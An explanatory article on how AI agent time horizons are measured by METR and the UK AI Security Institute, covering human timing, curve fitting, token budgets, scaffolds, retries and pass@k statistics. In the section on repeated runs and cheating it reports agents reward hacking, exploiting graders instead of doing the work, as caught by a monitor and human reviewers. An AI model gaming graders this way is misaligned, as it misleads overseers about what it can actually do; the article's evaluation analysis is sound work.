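# Token budgets, retries and best-of-k rules in measuring AI agent time horizons

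## How a time horizon is measured and which rules the evaluator chooses

An AI agent is a language model working inside a program that lets it run commands and read the results until it submits an answer. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that it should complete with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

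METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has applied it mainly to software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A year later, METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about twelve hours. Investors and policymakers now argue over the chart of these horizons, and campaigners for slower AI development have used it as evidence.

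However, a time horizon describes a model working under particular rules. The evaluator decides when to cut off a run, whether a wrong answer ends it, and how to count several attempts at the same task. Companies that sell agents, and the people who use them, may choose different rules, and the same model may then finish more or less of its work than its horizon suggests.

### Timing people

METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience, gives them broadly the same instructions and tools as the agents, and times them. The 170 tasks in the original suite ranged from choices that take about a second, such as identifying which file is a shell script, to projects that take 30 hours. When several people succeed at a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. For example, if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours (the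 square root of 2 × 8), whereas the ordinary average would be five. Human times spread out roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicted the models' performance better.

METR excludes failed human attempts from the calculation because its pay scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and move on to another task, so many failures had little to do with difficulty. But excluding them makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, and so understates the models' time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons with the failed attempts included and got figures 28 to 47% higher.

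Other tasks have no usable human time, so METR relies on an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts their share at 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's later suite. The measured times are also rough. By METR's analysis, 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Times also depend on who does the task, so a "four-hour task" means four hours for a competent newcomer. On a handful of real repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

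### Fitting the curve

A run is one independent attempt by an agent at a task, starting in a fresh environment and ending when the agent stops or is stopped. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task for each agent; METR later made six, according to its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A program marks each run as a pass or a fail. On tasks with a graded score, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance.

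METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b · (log2 h − log2 t)))

Here t is the human time for the task and p(t) is the predicted chance that a single run succeeds. The fitting procedure finds the 50% horizon, h, and the slope, b, for each agent. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is exactly one half. The slope sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The base-2 logarithm measures the gap between t and h in doublings, and only that gap matters.

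Suppose an agent has h = 2 hours and b = 0.6. A 30-minute task lies two doublings below the horizon, so p = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.2)), or 77%. A four-hour task lies one doubling above it, and p drops to 35%. To find the 80% horizon, set p to 0.8 and solve for t. The answer lies ln 4 / b = 2.3 doublings below h, at about 24 minutes. That gap is realistic: Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. (METR writes the formula with natural logarithms, which turns a slope of 0.6 into 0.87 and leaves the curve unchanged.)

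All the tasks together determine the curve, with less weight for each task that has many near-duplicates. When METR took the results for Claude Opus 4.6 and replaced every failure on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, the fitted curve became steeper. As a result, the 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. A more generous retry rule that repaired only careless slips on easy tasks could also lower the 50% horizon, even though the agent would succeed more often.

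The same multiple of the horizon can also represent different gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 human minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The suite ran out of tasks at the top of the range, and in May 2026 METR marked measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), draws on a wider set, which includes far longer and more open-ended tasks according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

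The formula has no term for how long the agent takes. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks in human time, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can work alone for two hours. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, but it does not publish their exact times because these vary so much with the company serving the model and with the setup. Short tasks strung together do not count as a long task either. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

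### A four-hour task, from start to score

In a hypothetical task that took skilled people four hours, a data pipeline produces wrong totals, and the agent must find and repair the fault. A hidden program then compares the repaired output with the correct figures.

Before the run begins, the evaluator chooses a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and working loop. In commercial products, it is usually called a harness. Most of the models in the 2025 paper used a simple scaffold called Modular. The model proposes one command, the scaffold executes it and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a usage limit. For o1, the researchers used another scaffold, Triframe. At every step, the model drafts six possible commands and scores each of them twice, and the scaffold executes the one with the best average. Triframe therefore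 selects among several attempts at each step, which requires the model to generate more text. METR chooses and adjusts the scaffold using a separate set of practice tasks.

Our agent starts reading code, and the token budget, the most tokens the run may use, now matters. Tokens are the fragments of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, that models read and write. What the evaluator counts as "use" makes a large difference because a model retains nothing between steps. At each step the scaffold sends it the whole context again: the instructions and every earlier command and result.

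In an invented but plausible example, the instructions take 2,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000 more, of which the model writes 500 and the tools return 500. After 200 steps the model has written 100,000 tokens and read about 20.3 million, counting repeated readings of the same tokens. The total is about 200 times the output, and the ratio keeps growing because doubling the steps roughly quadruples the reading. A budget of two million tokens would stop this agent after 61 steps if the evaluator counts everything, but after 4,000 steps if the evaluator counts only the tokens the model writes.

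A figure like "two million tokens" is, on its own, a poor guide to how much work an agent may do. It also matters how the budget treats cached input (repeated text whose processing the provider has stored and usually bills at a discount) and reasoning tokens (the working notes a model writes before it acts). A budget in total tokens may be far larger than the amount of new text in the run, and caching can make the bill much lower than the total would suggest.

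By step 200 the context in the example holds about 200,000 tokens, and it will eventually reach the context window, the most text the model can take in at once. Many scaffolds then use compaction, which replaces the earlier parts of the run with a summary so that the agent can continue. If the scaffold cuts the context from 100,000 tokens to 10,000 whenever it fills up, the model also reads fewer tokens at each step, so the same total token budget lasts longer. But the summary loses detail. If the agent noticed at step 30 that one input file had duplicate rows and the summary leaves this out, the agent may spend another 40 steps finding the duplicates again, or never find them.

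A wall-clock limit caps the real time a run may take, so it can end an attempt even when plenty of tokens remain. For example, if the agent has found the fault but needs three hours to rerun the whole pipeline and check the repair, it will fail under a two-hour limit. The clock also keeps running while the agent waits for a slow model provider, so the provider's speed can affect the result.

In the scaffolds that Kwa and colleagues describe, the run ends when the agent submits an answer. Submitting too early was one of the few single mistakes that carried a penalty in their tasks, and agents made it often. The researchers classed half of 32 failed runs by o1 as premature abandonment, in which the agent gave up midway and submitted nonsense or an unchecked solution, compared with 8 of 31 for an older version of GPT-4. If the rules allow further submissions, agents can recover from some of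 these failures. The number of attempts allowed also varied for the humans in the comparison. On the shortest fill-in-the-blank tasks, METR's timed staff could keep trying until they got the answer or skipped it, but on multiple-choice tasks they had only one attempt, to prevent guessing.

How much an extra submission helps depends on what the agent learns from the previous one. An agent that gets no feedback can still test its own work, for instance by recomputing the totals another way, but it may repeat its misunderstanding in the test. Kwa and colleagues observed that all the models they tested often had difficulty telling whether a solution was correct when the task offered no easy way to check. Asking a model to think again is also unreliable, because it can replace a right answer with a wrong one. With oracle feedback, the evaluator uses the hidden grader to tell the agent, during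 the run, whether its submission is correct. Given enough submissions, the agent can then solve a four-option question by elimination. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on the role of human judgment in autonomous AI systems, sensibly treats an agent's own recovery from mistakes during a run as part of what a horizon measures, but argues that using the true answers to decide when to stop turns the evaluation into a different problem.

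A restart is a new run on the same task after an earlier run failed or somebody abandoned it. The agent gets a clean environment and keeps nothing from the earlier run, including its mistakes. If the evaluator lets a success on the second run replace a failure on the first, the agent has had two chances. METR also has to repeat runs when its own infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing, but these repeats only replace measurements that those problems made invalid. After the runs finish, METR looks for reward hacks, where an agent got points by exploiting the grader instead of doing the work, and human reviewers decide the scores of suspicious runs. METR also checks whether the agent had enough tokens, since the result of a run that hits its budget may depend more on the budget than on the agent's ability.

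### Counting six runs

If the agent attempts the pipeline task six times and succeeds twice, the evaluator can report at least four different numbers for how good it is at the task.

Pass@1 is the probability that a single run succeeds, estimated as the fraction of runs that succeed. Here it is 2/6, or 33%. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For k = 2, the six runs form 15 pairs. One pair contains both successes, eight contain one success and one failure, and six contain only failures. At least one run succeeds in nine pairs, so pass@2 is 60%. Both runs succeed in one pair, so pass^2 is about 7%.

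Best-of-k means making k attempts and keeping the one picked by a selector, which may be a set of tests, another model or a person reading the results. The best-of-k success rate equals pass@k only if the selector never errs. Picking at random gives the same expected success rate as a single run. On the pipeline task, a selector that picks the successful attempt in three out of four pairs with one success and one failure would raise the success rate to 7/15, or 47%, compared with 60% for a selector that never errs.

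| Attempts (k) | pass@k | best-of-k with a blind selector | pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 60% | 33% | 7% |
| 3 | 80% | 33% | 0% |
| 6 | 100% | 33% | 0% |

METR's horizons are based on pass@1, the chance that a single run succeeds. The pipeline task therefore enters the fit with a success rate of one third. If an evaluator used pass@3 in the same formula, the task would enter at 80%, even though the agent was the same. The "80%" in an 80% horizon also refers to the chance that a single run succeeds, not the chance that the best of several runs does.

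An agent's repeated runs on the same task often all succeed or all fail. In METR's example, a GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes succeeded every time on roughly a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same clustering across 26 models. All of a model's runs on a task ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent draws from the fitted curve. Counting the best of six runs (pass@6) therefore raises the score only on tasks with mixed results, since it can't improve on six successes and is still zero after six failures.

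## The rules published by METR and the UK AI Security Institute

METR tries to give agents enough tokens that running out rarely decides the result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures cybersecurity horizons, although it knows that recent models would do better with more. A two-hour horizon from METR therefore does not mean the same thing as one from AISI.

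### METR's budgets and runs since 2025

In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues cut runs off at a "predefined usage threshold". They don't give a number for this threshold when they describe the scaffolds, but an appendix lists time, tokens and cost as the default limits on an agent's resources. When a fault in METR's infrastructure destroyed one of the eight planned runs on a task, they averaged the remaining runs.

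In November 2025, METR published a specific token budget in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget up to then. METR raised the budget partly because the OpenAI interface it used had no setting for generating several replies to one request, which made METR's scaffold use more tokens for each action.

METR does not say whether the 32 million tokens include input, cached input and reasoning tokens. The agent in the pipeline example adds 1,000 tokens to its context at every step. If it never compacts that context and the budget counts everything it reads and writes, 32 million tokens last for 250 steps. If the budget counts only what the model writes, they last for 64,000 steps.

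To check whether the budget was large enough, METR plotted each model's horizon against the tokens used, counting every run that had not yet finished as a failure. For example, if two of six runs on a task succeed within 5 million tokens and a third succeeds after 12 million, the task's success rate is 33% at 5 million tokens and 50% at 12 million. If the budget is large enough, the line reaches a plateau, where more tokens no longer noticeably raise the success rate. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gained only modestly beyond 5 million tokens, and METR concluded that the models on the plot were unlikely to benefit from higher budgets.

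The same plot probably understates how the model would do under a smaller budget, such as 5 million tokens. METR's scaffold reminds an agent to submit when its tokens are about to run out, and for some models this reminder produces a late bump in the score. An agent with a 32-million-token budget gets no reminder at 5 million. Under a real 5-million-token limit it would get one, and it might then submit a solution that it had already finished but was still checking. METR also warns against comparing token counts between models, because their interfaces and scaffolds differ.

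The choice of scaffold had a larger effect than the last few million tokens. METR estimated a 50% horizon of less than an hour for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's usual scaffold. A simple scaffold with automatic compaction also seemed to do worse than the usual one. These results were preliminary and came from a somewhat different set of tasks, and METR suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for other kinds of work.

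In January 2026 METR moved to a new version of the measure, Time Horizon 1.1. Its announcement describes two changes that affected the results. METR enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53. It also replaced Vivaria, the software it had used for evaluations since 2023, with Inspect, an open-source framework that AISI develops. The announcement gives no token limit or number of runs.

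GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes in the new version, although the model was the same. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to random noise between runs. To isolate the effect of the software, it also ran five models on the old tasks in both systems:

| Model | 50% horizon in Vivaria | 50% horizon in Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
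| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria. METR takes this as evidence that they were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts. On the new suite, each of the three models that METR tested in both systems had almost the same horizon in both. The software therefore explains little of the overall shift, but one model's horizon can differ by 20% because of changes unrelated to the model.

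METR's current measurements page describes six runs per task, each with a token limit and a time limit, but doesn't give either limit. The cut from eight runs to six hardly matters for the horizon. If an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task, the standard error of its measured success rate is 18 percentage points with eight runs and 20 with six. Much of the uncertainty in a horizon comes from which tasks are in the suite, as METR notes. METR apparently used even fewer runs per task in the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, where it counted 385 runs on roughly 100 of its longer tasks, or about four per task.

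### Repeated runs and cheating

METR expects the thousand or so runs of an evaluation to take about a day in theory. In practice, the whole process takes at least one or two weeks, partly because staff have to repeat runs after technical faults. These repeats do not give the agent a second chance as long as the reason for repeating a run is unrelated to whether the agent was failing.

Eight days after METR first got access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it learned that a bug might have affected the version it was testing and that it should ideally rerun the evaluation. METR based its main results on runs made after that. The possible bug made the successes as suspect as the failures, so rerunning did not favour the agent.

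Staff can bias the results if they look for faults only in failed runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in a third of its runs, and staff wrongly blame the environment for one failure in five and rerun those. The measured success rate rises from 33% to 38% because some of the reruns succeed. METR had a related problem when it reviewed failed runs by an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found seven tasks that seemed broken or ambiguous. Removing them raised the 50% horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called the procedure "highly biased" because nobody had checked the successful runs for tasks that were too easy to pass, and it kept the lower figure as its main result.

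Rules about cheating can change a measured horizon at least as much. METR had a monitor based on GPT-5 read the 385 runs, and it flagged 27 as possible reward hacks. Human reviewers judged that 14 of them were real, and METR rescored those from successes to failures. This changed fewer than 4% of the runs but lowered the horizon from about 3 hours 50 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes, and the top of its confidence interval from ten hours to six.

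If METR had counted the cheating runs as successes and also dropped the seven suspect tasks, the horizon would have been about 5 hours 15 minutes. Together, these two changes would almost double the result from the same runs. METR's decision not to count cheating as success seems right to me for a measure of ability at the task, since an agent that deceives the grader has not done the work.

### AISI's 2.5-million-token cap

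AISI measures horizons on its "narrow cyber suite", a set of self-contained tasks in which an agent must find and exploit weaknesses in a target system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports 80% horizons on this suite, with 2.5 million tokens per task and a simple scaffold. Under these conditions, AISI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at similar tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes.

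In METR's original suite, the same model had a 50% horizon of 122 minutes. Given the usual gap between METR's 50% and 80% horizons, its 80% horizon would be roughly 20 to 30 minutes. Most of the apparent gap between the two evaluators therefore comes from the success threshold. The rest could come from the tasks, the scaffold or the token cap, but we can't separate their effects using these two figures alone.

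AISI gives two reasons for the cap. A fixed budget makes results comparable across models and over time. Without the cap, the models also succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

The second reason is that evaluators need some failures to fit a curve like METR's well. They estimate h by finding the value that makes the observed successes and failures most likely. If an agent succeeds in every run on every task, a larger h always makes that record more likely, so the best estimate is infinite. Evaluators can get a finite estimate by penalizing extreme values (regularization), but the estimate then depends heavily on the penalty. The cap produces failures on the longer tasks, which help determine where the curve falls.

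The 80% threshold also helps when a suite has too few hard tasks, because the evaluator can still observe the 80% point directly when the 50% point has to be extrapolated. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours. With the slope used in the earlier example, an agent with an 80% horizon of 12 hours would have a 50% horizon of about 60 hours.

Even with the cap, the newest models in AISI's results had nearly reached the limit of the suite. Six of its tasks take people eight hours or more. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six in every run. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five in every run, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap, so the cap had caused its failures on that task.

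AISI accepts that its horizons understate what models can do, and it describes its cap of 2.5 million tokens as relatively low. It allows up to 100 million in its separate simulations of attacks on whole networks. It has also found that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher limits. If newer models lose more from the cap than older ones, a fixed cap also understates how fast models are improving. But a model that needs fewer tokens for the same work gains under a fixed cap too, even if it could solve nothing new with an unlimited budget. AISI's trend therefore reflects both what models can do and how efficiently they use tokens.

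In February 2026 AISI estimated that 80% time horizons on cyber tasks had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. It used METR's published results, excluding Claude Mythos Preview, to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks over the same period. The two rates are close despite the different budgets, but the tasks also differ and each estimate is based on a small number of models. Dropping any single model from AISI's cyber calculation gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

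| Rule | METR, software horizons | AISI, cyber horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Success threshold | 50% and 80% | 80% |
| Runs per task | About 8 in the 2025 paper, 6 on the current page | Not stated |
| Token budget | 32 million per run for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max; no general figure | 2.5 million per task |
| Tokens that count | Not stated | Not stated |
| Aim of the budget | Enough that more would add little | The same for every model, and low enough to leave some failures |
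| Time limit per run | Yes, length not stated | None stated |
| Scaffold | Chosen and adjusted on practice tasks | Simple |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 31 | 6 |
| Human times | Successful attempts where available, otherwise mostly estimates | Timed experts for over a third of tasks, estimates for the rest |

METR's one published budget, 32 million tokens, is almost 13 times AISI's 2.5 million, but the difference in how many steps an agent can take may be much smaller. If both budgets count all tokens read and written, the pipeline agent gets 250 steps from METR's budget and 68 from AISI's, less than four times as many, because it reads a longer context at each new step. METR's scaffold also spent extra tokens on each action.

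### Failed attempts by people

METR also set rules for the people it compared with AI agents. It paid them for up to eight hours per task, with bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. It recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and it discarded attempts that used forbidden AI tools.

METR applied different rules to RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research tasks. People had a fixed eight hours and instructions to get the best score they could. METR set the pass mark for agents at the average score of the people who worked for seven to nine hours. These people could use AI tools, so Kwa and colleagues warn that the human scores may be too high, which would make the tasks harder for agents to pass.

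On HCAST, the collection that supplies most of METR's longer tasks, 286 of about 460 human attempts succeeded. Only the successful attempts affect the task times, while every failed agent run lowers the agent's success rate. METR also dropped five of the 71 very short tasks it had written because more than one person failed them.

Suppose four people try a task. Two finish in four hours each, and two give up after six. METR would record this as a four-hour task. But an employer who hires such people one after another until somebody succeeds should expect one failure before the first success, and so expect to pay for ten hours of work. Whether the task's length should be four hours or ten depends on why the two gave up. Their time should count if the task was too hard for them, but not if they left because another task paid better.

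Kwa and colleagues applied the agents' rule to people by fitting a curve to the human attempts, including failures, and got a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half. By that measure, OpenAI's o3, at 110 minutes, had a longer horizon than the professionals, whom METR had paid to work for up to eight hours. The researchers consider the human figure artificially low because of the pay scheme and because some people got bored or lacked the expertise for the task, and they do not treat it as directly comparable with the models' horizons.

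Kwa and colleagues say the bias from leaving out failed human attempts is worst on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of November 2026 adds 28 to 47% to horizons, or about seven to ten weeks of progress at METR's estimated doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023. The trend would keep its slope if every model's horizon rose by the same percentage. But because the bias is worst on long tasks, it probably lowers the newest models' estimated horizons most, and Kwa and colleagues note that they may be underestimating the pace of improvement.

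Other features of the timing have the opposite effect. METR's researchers watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of a 5-to-15-minute task reading the instructions or working out how to submit. This overhead makes short tasks appear to take longer than the work itself does.

### Horizons above 16 hours

METR notes in its *February 2026 progress report* that the tasks behind its original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, and that it must build much longer ones. Time Horizon 1.1 more than doubled the number of tasks that take at least eight hours, from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and used estimates for the rest.

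The extra tasks narrowed the confidence intervals for a while. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, then solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and the interval widened again. METR estimated its time horizon at twelve hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). David Rein of METR stressed on Twitter how unreliable such an estimate is.

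METR issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours on May 8, 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page. To deal with the shortage of hard tasks, METR keeps a generous budget and tells readers not to trust measurements above that threshold, while AISI restricts the budget so that it can still calculate a time horizon.

METR had already estimated how high a horizon its earlier suite could produce. It imagined a "composite" agent that matched, on each task, the best of all the agents METR had tested. This agent's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven suspect tasks, at a time when GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. Picking the best agent after seeing the results favours whichever was luckiest, and some of the successes may have been cheating. METR doubted that anyone could build an agent that came close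 to this level with one attempt per task. The estimate gives a rough idea of how far selection with perfect hindsight can raise a horizon without better underlying models.

By November 2026, METR had published a capability update by Kinniment and colleagues whose title describes capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure". Besides the longer tasks, the update includes tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

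Extra attempts at such tasks take more work to grade. A hidden program can grade a thousand runs for almost nothing, but a person has to read each design for an evaluation. METR encountered this in its 2025 paper, where people scored repairs to METR's own code. Maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to score a run, and outside contractors took eight. The maintainers' scores correlated with one another at around 90%, but the contractors' scores did so at only 50 to 60%, so the same attempt could pass or fail depending on who scored it.

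Manual grading may also leave fewer runs to average over. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max two software projects that it expected to take a person more than 20 hours each, and graded the results by hand. The model had two runs at each project, and an early version had three at each. All ten runs failed, although one attempt at a program for planning stargazing trips got noticeably further than GPT-5 had. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR has also tried a measure based on money, the expenditure horizon, for research tasks with no natural pass mark, with budgets of up to $10,000 per run.

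## What probability theory predicts about retries and budget limits

An evaluator who allows an agent more attempts or more tokens will usually report a longer time horizon. How much longer depends mostly on why runs fail. If every failure were bad luck, counting only the best of six runs would lengthen a typical horizon elevenfold. But agents fail some tasks on every attempt, and METR's repeated runs suggest that for GPT-5 the factor would be closer to two.

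### Estimating pass@k from a few runs

The pair counting that gave the pipeline agent's pass@2 extends to larger groups. Its six runs, two of them successful, form 20 groups of three, and 4 of them contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 4/20, or 80%. With c successes in n runs, the general formula is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it to score Codex, an early OpenAI model that shares its name with the company's later coding harness. They generated 200 answers to each of 164 programming problems. The matching formula for pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k).

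A simpler method uses the observed success rate of one third to compute 1 − (2/3)³, which gives 70%. Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased. Suppose the agent's true chance of success is one third, so its true pass@3 is 70%. The number of successes will vary between sets of six runs, and the simple method underestimates pass@3 in the unlucky sets by more than it overestimates it in the lucky ones. Over many sets, its estimates average only 63%. The formula above gives 0%, 50%, 80% or 95% for zero, one, two or three successes and 100% for more, and its estimates average the correct 70%.

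An estimate from six runs is still very rough. With k = 6, the runs form only one group, so the estimate for a task can only be 0% or 100%.

The best settings for a model also depend on how many attempts it gets. Temperature, for example, controls how much a model's answers vary. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 worked best with one attempt and 0.8 with 100 attempts, because a more varied set of 100 answers is more likely to include a correct one. An evaluator who tunes a model for many attempts may therefore lower its pass@1.

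### If every run were an independent draw

Suppose all tasks of the same length are equally hard for an agent, and each run is an independent draw with the success probability p(t) from METR's curve. All k runs then fail with probability (1 − p)^k. At the pass@k horizon, this equals one half, so

1 − p = 2^(−1/k)

and the odds of success in a single run, p / (1 − p), are 2^(1/k) − 1. On METR's curve, the logarithm of these odds is b · (log2 h − log2 t). If we write x = −ln(2^(1/k) − 1) and solve for t, the new horizon is

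t = h · 2^(x/b)

With two attempts, x is 0.88. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* reports an average slope of roughly 0.6 on the original suite, so the horizon doubles 0.88/0.6 = 1.47 times, making it 2.8 times as long. With six attempts, x is 2.1 and the horizon doubles 3.5 times, making it about 11 times as long.

For pass^k, p^k must equal one half. The odds are then exactly the inverse of those above, and the horizon shrinks by the same factor. An agent with a two-hour horizon would have these others:

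| Attempts (k) | Chance per run at the pass@k horizon | pass@k horizon | pass^k horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 2 | 29% | 5.5 hours | 43 minutes |
| 3 | 21% | 9.5 hours | 25 minutes |
| 6 | 11% | 23 hours | 11 minutes |

When the success curve is flat, even a modest gain in success rate can lengthen the horizon greatly. At a slope of 0.25, a second independent attempt would multiply it by 11.5. METR left benchmarks out of its main comparison across domains if most models had slopes below 0.25, because human time is then too poor a predictor of difficulty.

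Even the same model can have different slopes on similar tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted curves to METR's public data. The GPT-5 results correspond to slopes of 0.77 on the original suite and 0.55 on the enlarged one. A second independent attempt would multiply GPT-5's horizon by 2.2 on the original suite and by 3.0 on the enlarged one.

### Tasks an agent always or never solves

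Tasks of the same length vary in how hard they are for an agent. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, sometimes solved another third and never solved the rest.

Suppose the middle third has even odds. A single run then succeeds with probability 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or 50%, as it should at the horizon. With six runs, the agent almost always solves the middle third, but gains nothing on the others:

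pass@6 = 1/3 + 1/3 × (1 − 1/2⁶) = 66%

If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, the agent would succeed at least once in six runs on 98% of tasks. Its successes cluster on the same tasks, which lowers that rate but raises the share of tasks on which it succeeds in all six runs. That share is 34%, compared with less than 2% under independence.

Zhao measured how much clustering changes the horizon by comparing the chance that one run succeeds with the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed (pass^2). For GPT-5 on the enlarged suite, the pass^2 horizon was about 1.4 times shorter than the ordinary one, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 1.7. It would have been 3.0 times shorter if the runs were independent. Zhao's estimates for the leading models on both suites range from 1.2 to 1.7 times shorter. Zhao also cites a preprint by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who found that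 pass^4 horizons were on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than ordinary ones. They would be 6.8 times shorter with independent runs and a slope of 0.6.

We can use the same figures to estimate the effect of a second attempt, since pass@2 for each task equals twice pass@1 minus pass^2. Applied to Zhao's curves, this lengthens GPT-5's horizon from 4 hours to 5.5, a factor of about 1.4. If attempts were independent, it would rise to 12 hours. For six attempts, Zhao's model gives a factor of about 1.8, compared with 14 under independence, though METR's few runs per task provide little evidence about that many attempts. The same model predicts a pass@6 of 62% for GPT-5 at its 4-hour horizon, close to the 66% from METR's thirds.

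Clustering could also arise if runs launched together failed together, for example because of a server fault. Zhao found no clear difference between pairs of runs from the same batch and pairs from different batches, but the test would often have missed a modest effect. Whatever the cause, extra runs on the same task add less information than the same number of independent runs would. Nguyen and Fithian allow for this by giving each run less weight when an agent has many runs on one task.

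An agent that fails a task six times in a row may still be able to do it. If its chance of success is 10% on each run, it will fail all six more than half the time. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, 10,000 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. The model solved 83% of the problems within 100 attempts and 98% within 10,000.

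Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, used these data to show how misleading the average success rate can be with a realistic number of attempts. The model solved the average problem 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them within ten attempts. With its actual success rates on the individual problems, it would solve 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128. Switching to a different model may not help much either, since Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between this model's success rates on the problems and those of Google's Gemma-7B.

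### Choosing among the attempts

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, but a user has to find the correct attempt. Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters with an improved version of Codex that solved 38% of problems in one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 78% when the researchers used the hidden tests to choose an answer, but only 45% when they chose the answer the model had given the highest average probability.

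Suppose the selector is a set of tests that accepts a correct solution with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f. The user picks at random among the accepted solutions and submits nothing if the tests reject them all. If each attempt is correct with probability p, an attempt is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted at all with probability s = a + f(1 − p). Iyengar shows that the chance of submitting a correct solution after k attempts is

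(a / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^k)

The first factor, a/s, is the share of accepted attempts that are correct, and it doesn't change with more attempts. The second is the chance that the tests accept at least one attempt, which approaches 100% as k grows. The success rate therefore approaches a/s but can't exceed it.

For the pipeline task, take one third as the agent's true chance of success, and suppose the tests accept 90% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones:

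| Attempts (k) | pass@k | best-of-k with these tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 56% | 47% |
| 3 | 70% | 57% |
| 6 | 91% | 67% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 69% |

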